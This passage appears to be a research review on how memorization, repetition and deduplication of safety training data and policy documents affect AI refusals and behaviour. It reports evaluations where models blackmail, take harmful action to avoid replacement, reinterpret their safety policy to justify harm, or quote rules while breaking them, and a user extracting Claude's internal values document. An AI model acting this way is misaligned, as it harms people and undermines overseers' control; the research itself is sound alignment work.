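The generated texts contained enough of the original data to train another model. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 cleaned examples from this process. On most of eight benchmarks, it scored about as well as a model trained on the original data. For example, it scored 60.5% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, compared with 61.2% for the other model. It did much worse on a test of following instructions, scoring 50% compared with 66%. None of the benchmarks measured refusals.

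Embedding similarity is also a limited measure of memorization for safety data, because a model that has learned to refuse will write refusals like those in its training data even if it hasn't memorized any particular one. A developer could estimate how much of the similarity comes from general behaviour by also comparing the generated texts with refusals held back from training.

Evidence conflicts on whether language models memorize training data during reinforcement learning. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a 2024 study in which models retained text memorized during fine-tuning even after reinforcement learning, but showed little sign of memorizing the reinforcement-learning data. Barbero and colleagues, however, found that a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The probability of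 some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during training. The method does not directly reward the model for writing the questions, and the researchers do not know why the probability rose.

Repeated prompts may also matter in reinforcement learning if it can cause this kind of memorization. The finding concerns mathematics questions, so it doesn't show whether a model would memorize harmful requests in the same way.

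### Repeating a small dataset

Training on a few examples many times provides some of the clearest evidence that memorization can accompany better performance. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions and other reasoning examples from the Olmo 3 data. They kept the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied the number of distinct examples.

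The table shows each model's memorization, measured by how many training tokens it predicted correctly, and its average score on two mathematics competitions and a science test.

| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo 3 7B, tokens predicted | Olmo 3 7B, test score | Qwen3-4B, tokens predicted | Qwen3-4B, test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 76% | 17% | 77% | 8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92% | 37% | 96% | 29% |
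| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 39% | 100% | 23% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38% | 100% | 12% |

Olmo and Qwen both did far better after eight passes through 6,400 examples than after one pass through 51,200. Olmo's score levelled off once it had memorized its training examples, while Qwen's fell as repetition continued. Part of Olmo's improvement came from learning to finish its answers within the length limit, which it did 24% of the time after one pass and 89% after 32. Kopiczko and colleagues found no definitive explanation for the rest of the improvement.

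Repetition may help a model learn to refuse in a similar way, since a refusal also has a structure the model must learn to start and complete. But reasoning tests are scored only on correct answers, and a safety developer also needs the model to answer harmless requests. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues described earlier, false refusals rose along with correct ones as training continued.

The useful amount of repetition varies between studies. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that models could train on the same fine-tuning data up to 64 times before their predictions on unseen text from the same domain got worse. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites the development of the SmolLM2 models, where the plateau came much earlier, after about ten passes through mathematics data. The same paper describes memorization as "neither purely harmful nor fully understood."

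Heavy repetition can also make a model lose more of what it has learned during later fine-tuning. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) trained a reasoning model on repeated mathematics solutions. In two later fine-tuning stages, this model lost 36 and 73 points more than a comparison version, which the paper attributes to the repeated text. Refusals learned from a few heavily repeated examples might be similarly fragile, but no one has tested this.

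Reducing memorization does not reliably improve general ability. Noor and colleagues tried two training methods. One caps each example's effect on the model, and the other also adds random noise.

| Training method for Llama-3.2-1B | Values recovered with 10 copies | Accuracy on a language-reasoning task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 79% |
| Capped | Near zero | 81% |
| Capped with noise | 0% | 47% |

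The two protective methods reduced memorization by nearly the same amount at ten copies, but one slightly improved task accuracy and the other greatly reduced it. A drop in memorization after deduplication would be an equally poor measure of how well the model handles new requests.

### From pretraining to safety data

Pretraining studies usually treat text that a model copies from its training data as a fault. Lee and colleagues counted all such text as a problem, whether it was a phone number, a common phrase or a quotation that a model ought to remember. They also did not study the possible harms of deduplication, though they mention that removing repeated passages could delete a text's attribution but leave its content.

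A developer may want a model to memorize a stock refusal, or to recall the content of a policy document such as the one a user recovered from a Claude model. If the model copies less training text after deduplication, it may be refusing in more varied words or refusing less often, and a measure of copying can't show which.

Fine-tuning also differs from most pretraining in the number of passes over the data. A model trains on each copy of a text once per pass. If a filter reduces 100 identical refusals to one, a model trained for three passes trains on that refusal 3 times instead of 300. With the ten passes that Kim and Kim used, it would do so 10 times instead of 1,000.

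In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, Llama memorized 16% of the values and Gemma-2-2B memorized 47% after 15 exposures (five copies over three passes). If repeated passes have about the same effect as copies within one pass, a model trained for many passes could therefore memorize some refusals that appear only once in the data. But extra passes would not restore the share of the data that a stock refusal had before deduplication, because they repeat every other example as well.

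Developers could also filter data by how likely the model is to memorize it, which might affect refusals more than ordinary deduplication does. Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorize. Removing the 10% of WildChat sequences with the highest predicted risk reduced the memorization rate of Qwen-2.5 1.5B from 4.9% to 2.9%, while removing a random 10% reduced it only to 4.5%.

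Accuracy on five general benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 percentage points, but none of them tested refusals. Because memorized conversations tend to share wording with many others, such a filter might select stock refusals and disclaimers first. A developer could check this before training by counting the refusals among the classifier's highest-ranked sequences.

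## Policy documents repeated in training

In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to write out a text of about 14,000 tokens that described the model's character and values and was not part of the system prompt. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that Weiss regenerated the response ten times and the only difference was one missing remark in parentheses. Amanda Askell, who had been working on the document at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real one and wrote that "we did train Claude on it, including in SL" (supervised learning). She added that most such extractions are faithful to the document, though not always completely accurate.

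Anthropic published the full document, now called a constitution, on January 21, 2026. It has over 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*), about two and a half times as many as the recovered text. Askell had said the document was still changing, so the two may be different versions.

The number of times Claude trained on the document is unknown. It can't be estimated from the memorization experiments described earlier, because they used short strings and much smaller models.

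Reciting a policy is also different from following it, and repetition in the training data could affect the two differently.

### Documents that discuss a policy

A developer can train a model on documents that discuss a policy instead of on the policy itself, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Another model writes thousands of these documents, such as blog posts, essays and stories. Kutasov and colleagues used SDF to teach Claude's constitution to pretrained models, then trained the models on a small set of ordinary conversations so that they could respond as assistants.

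Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the format of the training data mattered. They turned each document into a conversation, with a user question written by Claude that the document could answer and a lightly rephrased version of the document as the response. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on these conversations. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. They suggest that pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, whereas conversations mostly teach it how to use facts it has already learned.

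Among models trained on different sets of documents, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often in a fictional test. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models were not simply memorizing the text. But some models had trained on more documents than others, which could have improved recall and behaviour separately, so the correlation doesn't show that better recall causes better behaviour.

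Training on a large set of constitutional documents and positive stories about AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and the constitution does not directly mention the test scenarios, so the models had to generalize. The rate kept falling as the training set grew to 350 million tokens. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make a model harmless.

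The model's answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" still differed, even when later training included conversations that followed the constitution closely. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same gap. The model may have learned the policy partly as facts about a character, which did not fully carry over to its answers about itself.

### Three million tokens of advice

The same study compared two kinds of conversation for teaching good behaviour. In one, as in the test, an AI with a strong goal could achieve it by acting unethically. In the other, people asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned behaviour in the three fictional dilemmas described earlier, including the blackmail test.

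| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary good responses | About 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| Larger set of test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on about 10,000 demonstrations of the right action in very similar situations made little difference. Adding reasons to the demonstrations helped much more, and the advice data matched the best result with 1/28 as many tokens. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment.

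This is often a good argument for variety over repetition, but the experiment did not isolate variety. Claude rewrote every response in the advice data with the relevant section of the constitution in view, and without that step the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%. The small, varied dataset therefore also needed carefully written responses.

The result suggests that a developer could remove many test-like examples without losing much, provided the remaining data explain the behaviour well. Kutasov and colleagues didn't run a similarity filter on either dataset to test this.

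### The same examples after different policies

Policy documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a policy between pretraining and fine-tuning, a stage called midtraining.

In the simplest experiment, two copies of Llama-3.1-8B were trained on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One set attributed a preference for cream cheese over Brie to valuing affordable things, and the other to valuing American things. Both models were then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions on political questions.

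A more realistic experiment used a policy on how a model should respond to being replaced. The model acted as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced. It could take harmful action to prevent this. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, without midtraining, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

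Midtraining also let Qwen2.5-32B reach about the same level of safety with a fortieth of the fine-tuning data. If this carries over to refusals, a model already trained on policy documents might be less affected when a filter removes safety conversations. Removing the policy documents as well would take away that protection. Li and colleagues did not deduplicate either kind of data to test this.

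They also compared three versions of a policy with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed subrules. The amount of training text was the same for all three, so the documents about the bare rules had less material to cover and were presumably more repetitive. Both longer policies produced better behaviour. After training with the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases, compared with 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Restating a rule more often seems less useful than explaining it, though they did not count the repetitions.

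Later work found the effect of midtraining less reliable. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the cheese experiment with six models and both explanations, for 12 tests of whether the documents changed what the models learned from the conversations. Five tests showed no clear effect, and they describe the overall results as "small and inconsistent."

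The large reduction in misaligned behaviour replicated in Qwen2.5-32B, but it was easy to weaken. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the policy, misaligned behaviour rose from 6% to 31%, still below the 65% measured without midtraining.

### Models that recite a rule and break it

Baines and colleagues also built an experiment that let them control how often each part of a policy appeared. In it, a fictional AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a seven-clause Charter that ignores cost or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models on thousands of documents about one of these approaches, then on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches gave the same answer. They then tested the models on assignments where the two approaches conflicted.

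The main Charter dataset contained 47,633 documents, including manuals, news articles, emails and meeting minutes. Each document covered one of 24 assigned parts or treatments of the Charter, with about 2,000 documents for each. The models trained on every document four times.

The table shows how often models followed the Charter after training on different amounts of this text. The token counts include all four passes.

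| Charter tokens | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 5 million | 39% | 48% | Not tested |
| 19 million | 49% | 46% | Not directly comparable |
| 50 million | 65% | 62% | Not tested |
| 190 million | Not tested | 75% | 90% |
| 1 billion | Not tested | Not tested | 89% |

Models trained on unrelated text in place of the Charter documents followed the Charter between 18% and 43% of the time. Training on more documents about the same rules generally improved compliance in the two Gemma models, but going from 190 million to 1 billion tokens made no difference for GLM-4.5-Air. Each larger dataset added new documents to the smaller one, so these results concern additional restatements of the policy, not extra copies. The larger datasets also meant more training, which could account for part of the improvement.

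When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) in the later examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the Charter, the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter fell from 90% to 13%. Even after training on 1 billion tokens of Charter text, the rate was only 17%.

The two versions of GLM-4.5-Air behaved nearly identically in conversation. They answered questions about the Charter equally well, listed its rules when asked how to choose a crew, and expressed a similar preference for following rules over making a profit. Their behaviour differed only when they had to assign a crew. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a model sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter in its reasoning before choosing the cheaper crew anyway.

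A developer who measured only recitation would therefore have missed the change. Similarly, the text recovered from Claude is evidence that Claude memorized a policy, but Claude's behaviour has to be tested separately.

Deduplication could make such conflicts more influential. Suppose 0.5% of the examples contradict a policy and the rest follow it repetitively. If a filter keeps all the contradictory examples but only a quarter of the others, the contradictory share rises to about 2%. The number of contradictory examples stays the same, though, and Baines and colleagues didn't test whether the number or the share matters more.

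### Rules without demonstrations

Documents seem to work best when later examples demonstrate the same rules. In another test, every fine-tuning example followed the Charter, but two of the Charter's seven clauses never affected the answer. GLM-4.5-Air applied those two clauses in 53% of the relevant test cases after training on Charter documents, compared with 19% without the documents. Gemma 3 27B improved less, from 26% to 37%.

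Many of the documents contained worked examples of these clauses. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples with the same amount of general description, the benefit shrank in both models. Much of the learning had apparently come from the examples.

A second experiment used an invented version of Python with unusual rules. After training on documents about the language, GLM-4.5-Air used four of the rules in 75% of the test problems that called for them. Fine-tuning on 1,024 examples that demonstrated other rules, but not these four, reduced that share to 50%.

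A similar loss could occur if a filter deletes every conversation that demonstrates part of a safety policy. Documents describing that part might preserve some of the behaviour, but these experiments suggest developers shouldn't rely on such documents to replace the missing conversations. Neither experiment involved refusals or deduplication.

### OpenAI's results after reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests whether documents about AI behaviour still affect a model after extensive reasoning training. Researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) containing fictional scenarios in which an AI behaved well. A second model trained on the same number of documents about AIs behaving badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics,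 coding and other reasoning tasks.

The models differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions similar to the training documents. But on most tests of conversation, the model trained on good behaviour and the one trained on bad behaviour scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third model. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable.

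This seems to conflict with the lasting benefits that Kutasov and colleagues found, but the two studies used different documents and different later training. OpenAI's documents described fictional choices and did not explain a policy, and OpenAI deliberately left safety data out of the later training. Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents about a specific constitution, then used reinforcement learning on harmlessness. OpenAI notes that other kinds of documents, including ones about a model's specification, might generalize better, and that 340 million tokens may not have been enough.

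The result is still evidence that a large number of documents is not enough. If later training matters this much, the effect of removing some of the documents might vary widely between training processes.

### Google's filter for similar prompts

Google DeepMind provides the clearest documented case of an embedding filter in this kind of work. In 2026 its researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash to show a list of desired traits, using documents about Gemini and conversations that demonstrated the traits. Another Gemini model wrote scenarios for each trait, drafted responses and revised them. A final deduplication step removed prompts whose embeddings were too similar.

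The conversations improved results on all four safety tests, which differed considerably from the training data. The documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the conversations' benefit. Filtering similar prompts therefore did not prevent the model from learning general behaviour. Google DeepMind does not report the similarity threshold, how many prompts the filter removed, or the results without it, so the filter could have helped, done nothing or slightly reduced the benefit.

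Early models trained on documents were better at naming the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Getting midtraining to work took many weeks, and some attempts seriously damaged the model's general abilities.

Part of the solution was to look for recurring patterns in the data. In one early dataset, each example of asking a user for clarification was reasonable, but there were so many that the model learned to ask for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?" Many of the early documents also shared a plot in which a character criticized Gemini and then realized Gemini had been right. A filter that compares pairs of documents could miss such a plot if the settings and wording varied.

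To find these patterns, the researchers had a language model read batches of examples and list recurring features, then counted how often each feature appeared in a larger sample. They tested two patterns that each occurred in over 20% of the conversations: opening with emotional validation and opening with a direct verdict on what the user had said. For each pattern, they removed every example they had found and retrained the model.

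Removing the first pattern reduced validating openings from 26% to 20% of the model's responses. Removing the second reduced opening verdicts from 52% to 41%. Both models still avoided confirming a user's delusions about as well as the original, and much better than a model trained without synthetic data.

This study comes closer than the others to testing the removal of repetitive safety data. It suggests that a developer can delete a substantial share of the examples because they have the same form and still keep at least one of the data's benefits. But the researchers chose which examples to remove by a particular feature rather than by overall similarity, and those examples were conversations rather than policy documents.

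### What a similarity filter would do to policy documents

The filters described earlier would affect the policy text itself very differently from documents that discuss it. Exact hashing would reduce identical copies of a constitution to one.

A filter based on shared wording would usually keep documents that discuss the policy. Suppose two 550-word articles quote the same 50-word passage and share no other wording. If the filter compares five-word runs, the articles share 46 runs and each has 500 of its own, so their Jaccard similarity is only 46/1,046, or about 0.04.

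Baines and colleagues ran such a filter on their Charter documents, comparing runs of five characters and removing any document too similar to another, with a Jaccard threshold of 0.72. A later search of all of the main dataset and part of the larger one found no pairs above 0.85, though the first filter should already have removed those. They also rejected documents that copied 12 or more consecutive words from the Charter. The models still learned its content, so a model can learn a policy without repeated copies of its text, though it may well need them to recite a long policy word for word, as Claude did.

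In their instructions for writing documents, Kutasov and colleagues instead asked for direct quotations from the constitution where they fitted naturally. Anthropic has used the study's methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 could have learned the constitution's wording from the original, from quotations in other documents, or from both. A substring filter with a 50-token minimum could remove long quotations and leave the discussion around them. This might make the model worse at reciting the policy without making it much worse at explaining or following it, but no one has tested this.

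An embedding filter poses a different risk because it compares documents by meaning. It may treat thousands of documents that explain the same rule as duplicates, even if one is a podcast transcript and another is a short story. Deleting them could remove the varied restatements that these methods rely on. None of the studies tested this by comparing models trained on policy documents before and after embedding filtering.

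The Charter data allow a rough estimate of the possible loss. Suppose an embedding filter kept only one document for each combination of the 24 assigned topics and 68 document types. At most 1,632 of the 47,633 documents would remain, or about 6.5 million tokens over four passes. In the actual experiment, Gemma 3 27B followed the Charter 48% of the time after 5 million tokens and 75% after 190 million. If a filtered dataset worked about as well as an unfiltered one of similar size, most of the benefit would disappear. The loss might be smaller, because filtering would leave a more varied selection and a real filter might remove far fewer documents.

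### Variety and repetition

One could reasonably argue that removing similar documents should do little harm, because these methods depend on variety. To make their documents different, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude propose about a hundred types of document, split them into several thousand subtypes and write several documents for each. The instructions also banned common names such as Chen and Johnson. Documents that imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution openly worked best, and the researchers believe that their varied formats helped.

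In their published process, Claude then rewrites each document and scores it for consistency with the constitution. They list no deduplication step. The variety comes from how they generate the documents, which may leave fewer close copies to remove.

A blog post, a student's essay and a story can all convey that Claude should be honest, and the model may learn the rule more reliably because it appears in all three formats. An embedding filter that mostly responds to topic would treat these documents as redundant. A filter that also responds to format and situation might keep all three and remove only documents that add little.

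The existing experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from variety and how much from repetition. Baines and colleagues added new documents as they increased the amount of training, and Kutasov and colleagues changed the kinds of document as well as the number. Neither study compared many different documents with a few documents repeated to the same number of tokens.

That comparison would be easy to run with the Charter data. One model could train on the full set, another on the documents left by an embedding filter, and a third on the filtered documents repeated until they matched the original token count. If the third model followed the Charter as well as the first, repeated copies would be an adequate substitute for varied restatements. The test should separately measure whether each model can recite the Charter word for word, knows its rules and follows them, because GLM-4.5-Air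 still knew the Charter after it had largely stopped following it.

Until someone runs such a test, a developer can deduplicate policy documents separately from ordinary web text and set the embedding threshold by reading the pairs it would merge. The developer can then count the remaining documents for each rule and each type of situation to check whether the filter removed just copies or most of the explanations of one part of the policy.
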